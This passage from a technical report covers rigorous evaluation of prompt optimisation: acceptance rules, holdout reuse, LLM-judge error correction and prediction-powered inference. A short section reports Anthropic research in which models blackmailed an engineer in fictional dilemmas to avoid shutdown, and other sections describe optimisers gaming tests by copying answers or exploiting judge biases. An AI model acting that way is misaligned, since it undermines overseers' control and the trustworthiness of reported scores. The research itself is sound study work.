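
The fixed bet also makes PACE bad at detecting small improvements. A candidate that truly wins 60% of discordant items is better than the incumbent, but betting half the wealth each time loses more on the 40% than it gains on the 60%, so the wealth tends to shrink. This happens at any win rate below about 63%. PACE would reject the 60% candidate more than half the time, even with unlimited examples.

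The guarantee covers each decision separately, so a search that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept five of them on average. The guarantee also assumes that the candidate was fixed in advance and that the examples are fresh. Hu and Tang point out that it fails if a search picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses the examples in later rounds. ZayxShawn accepts that the theorem doesn't cover a whole run and relies on experiments for that.

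### Trials with one real gain, and with none

The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models, a reused selection set of 40 examples and a separate pool of 120 for checking each decision. In the first kind of trial, ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction into the starting prompt, so that removing it was the only large improvement available. An accepted change counted as a false commit if it did not raise accuracy on the separate pool.

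| Model and rule (five runs each) | Changes accepted per run | False commits | Gain on the separate pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3B, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

PACE found the real improvement in every run and accepted nothing else. But that is only ten accepted changes, and zero errors in ten is compatible with a true false-commit rate of up to 26%. The higher average gain at 3B is also uncertain, because greedy's results varied widely between runs.

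An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of examples did exactly as well as the betting version in these trials. The betting version can stop early, though, and with the 1.5B model it used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault that lowered the score by about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points on average and greedy recovered all 18, although 17% of greedy's accepted changes were harmful.

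In the second kind of trial, no large improvement was available and the models sampled their answers at random, so scores varied from run to run. Greedy accepted between 13 and 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, while PACE accepted fewer than one per run. Greedy's changes clearly harmed only the smallest model, which lost 4.9 points.

### Whole runs on a reused selection set

Hu and Tang's preregistered study gives a less favourable picture of strict rules. Alongside greedy acceptance, it tested three alternatives over complete runs of 20 rounds:

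- McNemar's test at the 5% level, which with 16 examples requires at least five wins and no losses.
- Select-then-confirm, which picks the best candidate on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- A Bayesian rule, which uses a pilot run to learn how good proposals usually are, then accepts a candidate only if its estimated true gain is positive.

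The Bayesian rule is strict when most proposals are harmful and the selection set is small. In the simplest version of the model, the measured gain must exceed m × e²/s², where m is the average harm done by a proposal, s is the spread of true effects and e is the standard error of the measured gain. If m and s are both 7 points and e is 8, the threshold is about 9.1 points. With a set 16 times as large, e falls to 2 and the threshold falls to about 0.6 points.

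The table gives the average held-out gain in eight runs with 16 selection examples, in percentage points:

| Task and model | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

None of the three stricter rules beat greedy overall. The Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points behind on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead, and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points behind. McNemar's test lost most of the available gain on TREC.

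The strict rules prevented bad changes. Greedy accepted 69 changes across these 32 runs, and 19 of them lowered held-out accuracy. McNemar's test accepted only three, and none were harmful. But on TREC it also rejected many real improvements, whose gains outweighed the harm it avoided.

Stricter acceptance rules also did little to reduce the overstatement. Across the four settings, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by an average of 16.7 points with greedy acceptance, 15.9 with the Bayesian rule and 13.1 with select-then-confirm. The gap was only 4.1 points with McNemar's test, but most of those runs kept the original prompt, so there was little improvement to overstate.

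PACE itself was not among the rules in these complete runs. Hu and Tang tested the published version only on single decisions with fresh examples, where the figures show the average change in held-out accuracy per decision:

| Selection examples | Greedy | PACE |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −0.47 | +0.02 |
| 32 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 64 | +0.24 | +0.25 |
| 128 | +0.50 | +0.43 |

PACE avoided greedy's losses on the smallest sets, mostly by accepting almost nothing, and had no advantage on the larger ones.

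They also ran complete searches with a related betting test that adjusts the size of its bet based on earlier results. They did only three runs per setting, so the results are rough. With 16 examples, this test never accepted a change, so it missed the 9 to 16 points that greedy gained on TREC but avoided the 4 to 5 points that greedy lost on Banking77. With 64 examples, it accepted eight changes in 18 runs, none of them harmful. On TREC, its gains were about 2 points below greedy's with the 1.5B model and 9.5 points below with the 7B model.

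### Why the two studies disagree

The size of the available improvements probably explains most of the difference. Removing ZayxShawn's planted fault raised accuracy by more than 50 points, enough to produce many wins on 40 examples. On TREC, the first rewrite by a Qwen2.5 model typically added 5 to 7 points, and later changes added more. Five wins and no losses on 16 examples is a measured gain of 31 points, so a test that requires this will usually miss a true gain of 7. With 64 examples, McNemar's test came closer to greedy on TREC, gaining 14.6 points to greedy's 18.5 with the 1.5B model.

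Reusing the selection set may also make greedy acceptance safer than it looks, because later candidates have to beat the incumbent's lucky score. When Hu and Tang drew new examples every round in one exploratory setting, the greedy rule accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and its held-out gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. A system that samples its answers and is rescored each round might also lose this protection, which would help explain the constant churn in ZayxShawn's second set of trials.

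The evidence that greedy acceptance makes systems worse is fairly weak. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy on Banking77 by 5.4 points with 16 examples, but in the larger preregistered study the loss was 0.6 points, well within the range expected by chance.

Greedy acceptance is therefore a reasonable default for the detector team, because its search ends with a held-out test and the current version stays in service if the new one fails. A team whose optimizer deploys each accepted change immediately lacks this protection, so it should use a strict test, even though that means missing some improvements.

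### Hiding results from the searcher

Two methods from 2015 limit what the searcher can learn from a reused set without restricting the choice of candidates. Both predate LLM pipelines and come from research on data analysis and machine-learning competitions.

The first is the reusable holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm for it called Thresholdout. The algorithm compares a version's score on the training set, which the searcher can see freely, with its score on the held-out set. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training score, so the searcher learns only that there is no sign of overfitting. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

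The noise stops the searcher from working out individual labels. How much information can leak depends on 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, σ is the amount of noise and n is the number of held-out examples. Keeping this quantity at 0.1 limits the average bias to about 10 points, but would be impractical for the detector team. With 200 examples and a budget of ten, σ would have to be 1, which is as large as the whole scale from 0 to 100%.

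Competitors mainly need to know whether they have beaten the best score so far, which the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle. Blum and Hardt (2015) use this in *The Ladder*. Their method announces a new score only if the score beats the previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the method repeats the old best.

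Suppose the best accuracy so far is 90% and the margin is 2 points. Submissions that score 91.5% and 60% both get the answer "90%". The searcher can't exploit small fluctuations because the announced score doesn't show them. With this margin, the announced score can improve at most about 50 times, which limits the number of possible sequences of feedback, as disclosing only pass or fail did in ease.ml/ci. Unlike ease.ml/ci, the Ladder doesn't need to limit the number of submissions.

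Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that calculates its own margin as the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) notes that this is almost a paired t-test. The margin is lenient, since a submission that is no better would clear it by chance about 16% of the time. Even so, the Ladder's bias stayed small under an attack designed to inflate scores, while an ordinary leaderboard soon became inaccurate. On real entries from a Kaggle competition, the Ladder's ranking was very close to the original, which had little overfitting to correct.

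The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is too weak for small sets. By its formula, after 100 submissions to a set of 200 examples, the announced score could be wrong by more than 50 points in the worst case. The practical results are better, but they don't show how the Ladder would perform on 40 positives.

Neither method fits GEPA's selection set, because GEPA needs the result on every example. The Ladder could still be useful for limiting what developers learn from the held-out set. If the team does test several final versions, it will contaminate the set less by learning only whether each one is clearly better than the last.

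### SIREN: repeated splits after the search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, leave the search as it is and change how the team reports the result. Their method, SIREN, works as follows:

1. When the search ends, freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a pool of examples that the search has not used, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score the shortlist on one half to decide how much weight each candidate gets.
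4. Measure the candidates on the other half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

SIREN then randomly reweights the examples many times, without rerunning the search, to estimate a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the choice and the measurement.

A simulation of the problem SIREN is meant to solve compared two equally good systems, one with 50 candidates and the other with three. When each system was given its best candidate's score on the same 500 examples used to choose that candidate, the system with 50 candidates appeared to win 94% of the time. Its score was 4.0 points too high on average, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.3 points of the truth.

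Zhang and colleagues also tried SIREN on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 11 open models. With Yi-1.5, one of these models, the default prompt scored 19.6% on maths. After a DSPy search with a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the best candidate scored 21.4%, which would favour deploying it. SIREN's figure was 19.3%, which would favour keeping the default.

That reversal is weaker evidence of overstatement than it seems, because the two figures describe different deployment decisions. SIREN's weights were very even in these experiments. Two candidates scoring 30% and 20%, for example, would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. SIREN's figure was therefore close to the shortlist's average score, which is what a team could expect if it picked a candidate almost at random. A team that deploys the best candidate should usually do better.

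Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing each method's estimate with the fresh-data performance of the rule it describes. The average error was 0.22 points for the best candidate's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both also correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. The evaluation pools had more than 1,100 questions and the shortlists only six or ten candidates, so there was little winner's curse to correct.

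The even weights are meant to keep the confidence intervals reliable. In another simulation, with two candidates of similar quality, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the method always chose the higher scorer. Softer weights kept this figure between 93.7% and 96.0%. But the detector team will deploy one prompt and needs to know that prompt's recall, so it is simpler to choose the prompt on the selection set and score it once on the held-out set.

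### A small audit after the search

Hu and Tang tested the simplest remedy on 151 runs with 16 selection examples. They scored the starting version and the current one on a few examples that the search had never used, and took the difference as the estimated gain. The true gain averaged 6.2 points. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, the typical size of a single estimate's error.

| Estimate of the gain | Average bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
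|---|---|---|
| Search's own selection scores | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection scores, corrected for estimated noise | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 unused examples | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 32 unused examples | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| 64 unused examples | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused examples | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The correction in the second row needs no new labels. It shrinks each winner's lead over the other candidates in its round by the share that looks like noise. This removed most of the average bias, but with greedy acceptance, the average error in individual settings still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. The correction can't detect errors that all the candidates in a round share.

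An audit with 64 examples takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search uses. It removes the bias, but its typical error of 5.7 points is almost as large as the average gain. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred examples.

The detector needs little compute, so most of the effort goes into labelling. Clinicians could label 64 conversations in a little over five hours, but if one in five is positive, only about 13 would count towards recall. The team's existing held-out set has 40 positives. If the two versions disagreed on 15% of them and the true gain in recall were 10 points, the measured gain would have a standard error of 5.9 points. With the 180 positives needed to test the 90% bar, the standard error would be 2.8 points.

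## Whether a language model can stand in for human labels

Much of the clinicians' labelling in the running example would be unnecessary if a language model could do it. A model could label the conversations or grade the chatbot's replies to users at risk, which simple code can't grade. Suppose the company wants no more than 10% of those replies to fail the clinicians' standard and asks an LLM judge to grade them.

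### The case for LLM judges

Human labelling is slow and expensive, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that disagreement between annotators makes results hard to reproduce when evaluation has to run continuously. At five minutes per reply, a clinician would need about 417 hours to grade 5,000 replies. Grading every output in one of GEPA's published searches by hand would take 150 to 590 hours, depending on the task. Without a model judge, work on this scale would often go ungraded.

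An LLM judge costs far less than human labeling. In one ranking task in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a frontier model found all the top items for about $0.42.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described two main ways to use a model as a judge: having it pick the better of two answers, or having it score a single answer. Comparisons pick up subtle differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores are more likely to shift when the judge model changes. An approval test with a fixed threshold needs each answer judged on its own, because a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good enough.

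### How judges err

Language models used as judges can favour an answer because of its position. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked frontier models which of two research proposals experts would prefer. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders removes the direct effect, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate after averaging.

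LLM judges can also give different verdicts on the same input. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that on 43% of pairs, the judge's chance of preferring a given item was between 20% and 80%, so repeated calls would often disagree.

*Relative Bias* (2025) notes that paraphrasing or reformatting can also change a verdict. One remedy is to combine several prompts. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that combining prompts made a judge of toxic comments more accurate than either of two single prompts.

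*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes other documented biases, towards longer answers, confident answers and the judge's own writing. Length bias can hide an improvement. In a simulated example, a new prompt made feedback shorter and raised its true quality by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge rewarded length and scored the new version 0.08 points lower. The judge still agreed closely with human scores overall (an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect).

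### Correcting the failure rate

A pass-or-fail judge, like the risk detector, has a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR). Here a "positive" is a failed reply, so these are the shares of bad and of acceptable replies that the judge rejects. The judge's rejections come from both groups:

observed failure rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

If an LLM judge flags 90% of bad responses (a TPR of 0.90) and 5% of good ones (an FPR of 0.05), a chatbot that truly fails 10% of the time appears to fail 13.5% of the time. One that truly fails 2% of the time appears to fail 6.7% of the time, and most of the responses flagged are good ones. When the true failure rate is above 33%, the measured rate is too low instead of too high.

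Like wrong gold labels, the judge's errors make real improvements look smaller, so a fall in the true failure rate from 20% to 10% looks like a fall from 22% to 13.5%. If the judge's error rates differ between versions, they can also create a false improvement. Suppose two versions both fail 20% of the time, but the candidate writes longer replies and the judge catches only 70% of its failures. The measured failure rate would be 22% for the incumbent and 18% for the candidate. A team that suspects this bias should measure, separately for each version, how often the judge catches failures and how often it flags acceptable replies.

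Turning the formula around gives an estimate of the true rate:

true failure rate = (observed failure rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge rejects 12% of replies, the corrected failure rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/0.85, or 8.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes this correction from a 1978 method for medical screening tests and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. A team has to estimate those rates from a calibration set, which is a sample graded by both people and the judge.

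In their simulations, intervals based on raw judge scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals can be wide, though. When GPT-4.1 mini judged which of two chatbots gave the better answer on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on such pairs, the intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### When a corrected judge beats human labels alone

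A team with 200 human labels could use them to calibrate a judge, or it could ignore the judge and calculate the failure rate directly from the labels. Lee and colleagues worked out which gives the more precise estimate when the judge can grade unlimited outputs. For a judge that is equally accurate on failures and successes, the required accuracy depends on how common failures are:

| True failure rate | Accuracy the judge needs |
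|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 1% | 99% |

When failures are rare, the judge must be more accurate because it can wrongly reject many acceptable outputs. A small uncertainty in its false positive rate (FPR) then becomes a large uncertainty in the corrected failure rate.

None of the seven LLM judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough to stand in for human labels, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Users' votes on Chatbot Arena are partly a matter of taste, so some of the judges' apparent errors there may be reasonable disagreements.

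### A certification test for judged outputs

Feng and colleagues turn the correction into a pass condition. The test assumes that the true failure rate is at or above the tolerated rate, and certifies the system only if the judge reports fewer failures than a threshold c:

c = r − z × √( r(1 − r)/N + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ )

where

- a is the tolerated failure rate
- r = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a is the failure rate the judge would report, on average, for a system exactly at that limit
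- N is the number of outputs graded only by the judge
- n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of human-labelled failures and successes
- z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false pass.

The three terms under the root are the uncertainty from the sample of judged outputs, from the TPR and from the FPR.

Suppose the clinicians graded 200 replies, chosen to include 50 failures and 150 successes. The judge rejects 45 of the failures and about 5% of the successes, and then grades 5,000 new replies. The company tolerates a 10% failure rate, so r is 13.5%. The terms under the root are 0.000023, 0.000018 and 0.000257, which gives a standard error of 1.73 points and a margin of 2.84 points. The failure rate from the judge's grades must therefore be below about 10.7%, which is a corrected rate below about 6.7%.

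The FPR term makes up 86% of the variance, so grading more replies with the judge hardly helps. Even unlimited judged replies would raise the corrected bar only to 6.8%, while having 600 human-labelled successes instead of 150 would raise it to 8.0%.

The judge adds little here. If the clinicians had graded 200 randomly chosen replies and the team had ignored the judge, the same kind of approximation would set the bar at about 6.5%. Feng and colleagues also give a condition under which their test is more likely than human labels alone to certify a good system. This judge meets that condition only if the system's true failure rate is above about 8%, and a system that close to the limit would usually fail either test.

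The 5% limit on false passes is approximate, and it is less accurate when the calibration set is very small or failures are rare. Feng and colleagues also warn against choosing the judge on the calibration set, because the winner's curse would make the chosen judge's FPR look too low.

### Prediction-powered inference

Feng's test uses the human labels only to measure the judge. If the labelled replies are a random sample, they also provide direct evidence about the failure rate, and the test ignores it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses that evidence. In its basic form, the estimate is

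the judge's average on all outputs + the average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled outputs.

Suppose the judge rejects 13.5% of 5,000 replies. On a random 200 of them, it rejects 13% and the clinicians reject 9.5%. Subtracting the 3.5-point difference from 13.5% gives an estimate of 10% for the clinicians' rejection rate on all 5,000. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1 estimated from the data, so a useless judge has little effect on the result.

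This method never estimates the TPR or the FPR. It also works for scores from 1 to 5, and can correct comparisons between versions. The value of the judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human ones. With n human labels among N outputs, Arawjo gives the effective number of human labels as

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

For the judge in the example, ρ² is about 0.56 when 10% of replies fail, so 200 labels among 5,000 replies are worth about 430. The methods compare as follows, if all the calculations use the normal approximation:

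| Method | Highest estimated failure rate that passes | Chance that a system truly failing 5% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random human labels alone | 6.5% | 84% |
| Feng's test, 50 labelled failures and 150 successes, 5,000 judged replies | 6.7% | 80% |
| PPI, 200 random human labels among 5,000 judged replies | 7.6% | 98% |

PPI usually certified good systems more often than Feng and colleagues' method in their own experiments too. They accept this drawback because their method shows how the judge errs, which helps a team choose or repair a judge.

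Lee and colleagues also show that correcting for the judge's TPR and FPR still works when failures are more common in the calibration set than in live use, as long as both rates are the same in the two settings. Basic PPI doesn't work with such a set. If the team applied it to the deliberately chosen 50 failures and 150 successes, the method would estimate a failure rate of about 12% for a chatbot whose true rate is 10%. A team should use PPI if it can draw a random sample, and correct for TPR and FPR if it already has a set enriched with failures.

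*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the average squared error by up to 9%, and by up to 30% when outputs were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The method reduces variance but introduces some bias, so a team would need to check that it doesn't increase false passes before using it in a gate.

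A team can even correct AI labels without any human labels, by comparing several imperfect labellers. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) does this by assuming that the labellers' errors are independent after accounting for features such as an item's difficulty. It recommends methods that use human labels when independence is doubtful and a team can collect them. Independence is doubtful for the risk detector, because several language models could easily miss the same private code for self-harm.

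### Judges that are no better than the system

The effective-labels formula also limits how many human labels a judge can save when it makes at least as many mistakes as the system it grades. Suppose the chatbot fails on 100 of 1,000 replies and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge catches every failure and all its mistakes are false alarms, so it rejects 200 replies, half of them wrongly.

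That judge has a ρ² of 0.44, so even with unlimited judged replies, each human label is only as useful as 1.8 labels without the judge. In general, if a system fails on a share f of its replies, and f is less than half, such a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 2(1 − f). This is always below two, so the judge saves less than half of the human labels.

The limit matters most for the most capable models, because there may be no stronger model to judge them. It also means a judge has to improve along with the system. A judge that errs on 5% of outputs is better than a system that fails on 10%, but it loses that advantage once the system's failure rate falls to 5%.

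The limit may not apply if grading is easier than doing the task, or if the judge has information that the system lacks. For example, a judge of the chatbot's replies could be given the clinician's written reason for each label. Using a model to label conversations for the detector is riskier because the judge and the pipeline do the same task. If the pipeline misses 10% of at-risk users and the labelling model misses the same people, the pipeline's measured recall will be 100%.

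### High agreement and small samples

Arawjo's simulations show that it is unsafe to treat a judge's scores as human scores just because the judge agrees well with people, as teams often do. With biased judges and scores from 1 to 5, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on standard measures, a range usually described as "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent bias looks like a clear effect when a judge's scores have little random noise. With pass-or-fail labels, higher agreement reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

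Arawjo demonstrates the problem on 860 real student essays on four topics. Six language models scored each essay, and their average score agreed with those of trained human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66. A standard test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed none (p = 0.47). PPI with 30 human-scored essays per topic also found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays received human scores, PPI produced a false finding 3.7% of the time.

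Arawjo's open-source package, evalstats, applies these corrections automatically. It requires at least 15 human labels per version, and Arawjo recommends 30 or more, drawn at random. A judge is usually worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and isn't worth using if ρ² is below 0.2. At 0.4, adding the judge is like having about 1.5 times as many human labels, but the absolute gain can still be small. With 30 human labels and 300 judged outputs, the judge adds the equivalent of only 17 labels.

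The package also covers small tests without a judge. Arawjo compared interval methods on sets of 15 to 100 examples and found that bootstrap intervals were nearly always too narrow. For the difference between two versions on the same pass-or-fail examples, a simple adjusted interval by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases and gave fewer false positives than the Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

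Another demonstration compared eight prompts for sorting support tickets and treated the one that did best on all 120 tickets as the true best. Picking the highest scorer on a random 20 tickets gave the wrong prompt 43% of the time. evalstats could rule out even the worst prompt only 3% of the time with 20 tickets, but 97% of the time with 80.

### TASTE: when experts disagree too

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. That is hard to defend for the task in TASTE, which tests how well judges predict experienced researchers' preferences among proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic explains that only human judgement can check the answers, so the benchmark measures agreement with people.

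Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, and counting only judgements made with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%.

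The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That researcher's preference is the gold label. Other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher agreed with the label an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. With 92 pairs, Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and probably more because some proposals appear in several pairs.

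The models made some of their errors because they focused on how well a proposal answered the research question, which the instructions said not to do. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

Noisy labels explain little of the gap between the model and the researchers. If each pair has a right answer and researchers err independently, 77% agreement implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A model that matches 60% of their labels would be right only about 64% of the time.

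But many of the disagreements reflected differing judgments rather than errors. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% to different views of what makes research valuable. Disagreements about value may have no right answer, and a judge that matched one researcher perfectly would still disagree with another.

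A commenter on the LessWrong post about TASTE objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about six minutes working alone on each proposal and four more discussing it, while the models used few tokens and apparently could not search the web. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, so a better setup might raise it further.

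Poor agreement with experts also doesn't prove that a model has poor research judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models on the results of the experiments they designed for a fixed problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same result. Designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals, but the study shows the advantage of scoring against outcomes when a task has them.

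The same arithmetic can show whether a task suits a judge before anyone builds one. If the two answers are equally common, 60% agreement gives a ρ² of 0.04, so Fable 5 would save almost no labels on TASTE. Even a second expert, who agrees 77% of the time, would have a ρ² of only 0.29, which is below the minimum Arawjo recommends. The two clinicians who labelled the detector's 200 conversations had a higher ρ², 0.47. If a model agreed with the first clinician as well as the second did, each of the first clinician's labels would be worth up to 1.9 labels, so the team could reasonably try one.

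## When the search learns the test items or the grader

A lucky score tends to fall when the team tests the winner on fresh examples. But a search can also produce a repeatable gain in score that has nothing to do with the quality the team wants. For example, a prompt that contains the test answers will score well on every run of that test, and one that exploits an LLM judge's biases will score well even on fresh examples, as long as the same judge grades them.

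### Answers written into the prompt

GEPA reads its feedback examples, so it can copy their answers into the prompt. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this inflates scores. The agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. Each report gets a score from 0 to 1, based mostly on whether the cited pages support its claims, but a wrong answer gets zero. GEPA had 24 questions for feedback and 24 for selection. The held-out set had 500, and no topic appeared in more than one of the three sets.

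The optimizer copied feedback questions, with their answers and sources, into the winning prompt, where they made up nearly half the words. The prompt gained 0.202 on the selection set but only 0.079 on the held-out set, as one might expect if the copied answers were inflating the score. But the gap between the two gains ranged from 0.034 to 0.160 across three runs of the search, which suggested that chance played a large part.

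To find out whether the copied answers earned anything, Lumer and colleagues scored the original and winning prompts on the feedback questions themselves, and on new questions about the same topics:

| Questions | Gain over the original prompt |
|---|---|
| 24 selection questions | 0.202 |
| 24 feedback questions | 0.090 |
| 96 new questions on the feedback topics | 0.112 |
| 500 held-out questions on other topics | 0.079 |

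The gain on the feedback questions was about the same as on the held-out ones. Only half of the feedback questions were on topics covered by the copied answers, and that half gained no more than the other half (0.089 versus 0.090). Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gain was overstated because the winner was picked on 24 questions with a noisy judge. The design supports this conclusion, because answers to feedback questions could hardly help on selection questions about other topics.

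Copied answers could inflate the score much more on a task where the original system often gets the answer wrong. Here, the system already answered 92% of the feedback questions correctly with both prompts, so an answer key could add little.

The gain that carried over came largely from general rules, such as giving one citation per claim and checking that the page supports it. Without the copied answers, the prompt gained 0.047 on 100 held-out questions, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. Detailed feedback seems to have helped GEPA find these rules. When GEPA received only an overall score, the held-out score fell by 0.021 instead of rising by 0.075, though each figure averages only two runs.

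Lumer and colleagues propose, but did not test, a penalty that lowers a candidate's score in proportion to the words it shares with the feedback questions. A simple version would work badly for the risk detector, because any useful instruction about suicidal thoughts shares words with conversations about them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a narrower check that rejects a prompt change if it copies about ten or more consecutive words from a feedback case or includes a name that occurs in only one case.

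### Splits by topic or source, and what they miss

The held-out figure of 0.079 is believable because Lumer and colleagues split the questions by topic, grouping them by source article and assigning each whole group to one set. The detector team should likewise split its data by user, so that one person's conversations never appear in both the feedback and held-out sets. A conversation that a clinician wrote as a contrast to a real one should stay in the same set as the original.

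A split by topic can still fail to expose narrow rules that suit the whole dataset. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that optimized prompts often become longer and fill up with such rules, such as an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables in an object-counting task. A prompt like this can do well on held-out examples from the same source and badly on harder or slightly different versions of the task. The paper's method discards feedback that seems tied to a single example and steers the optimizer towards shorter, more general prompts. On altered tasks, its accuracy was up to 11.8% higher than TextGrad's.

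Held-out examples also share their formatting with the examples used in the search. When Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, changed the layout of the task descriptions and the order of fields in the tool outputs for 21 held-out coding tasks, the gain from an automatically improved harness fell from 8.57 points to 3.81. That drop equals one task in 21, so it is weak evidence on its own. In their remedy, a second program searches for harmless format changes that shrink the gain, and later versions of the harness must withstand them. With this method, the harness kept 10.48 points of an 11.43-point gain.

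The detector's gold set is exposed to this problem because the team added positives deliberately. If the positives came from a different database than the negatives and show dates in a different format, an optimizer could learn to flag the date format and still score well on the held-out set. The team can check for this without new labels by putting every conversation into one new format and scoring the pipeline again.

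The strongest check on whether a gain carries over is a different kind of test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic on a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers changed the model's weights, not its prompt, but the problem is the same. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate to 15%, and training it on examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%.

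However, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which users faced the dilemmas and the model advised them, matched the best test result and did better on the audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near-copies of a test risky because the model can stop failing the test while most of the misbehaviour remains. The detector team would face the same risk if it tuned on hundreds of variations of the case of the man who rehomed his dog.

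### Searching and reporting on the same benchmark

Some studies of harness search don't hold out any tasks. The optimizer sees test results from a benchmark, and the researchers then report the final harness's score on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues examined this practice on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They compared harness search with simpler ways of spending the same budget of five attempts per task. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and uses the task's unit tests to pick one that works. Sequential refinement shows the agent its last attempt and the test result before it tries again. The figures are averages over three models, in percent:

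| Method, with unit tests available | Average score | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 67.6 | – |
| Harness search | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 76.9 | 87.1 |
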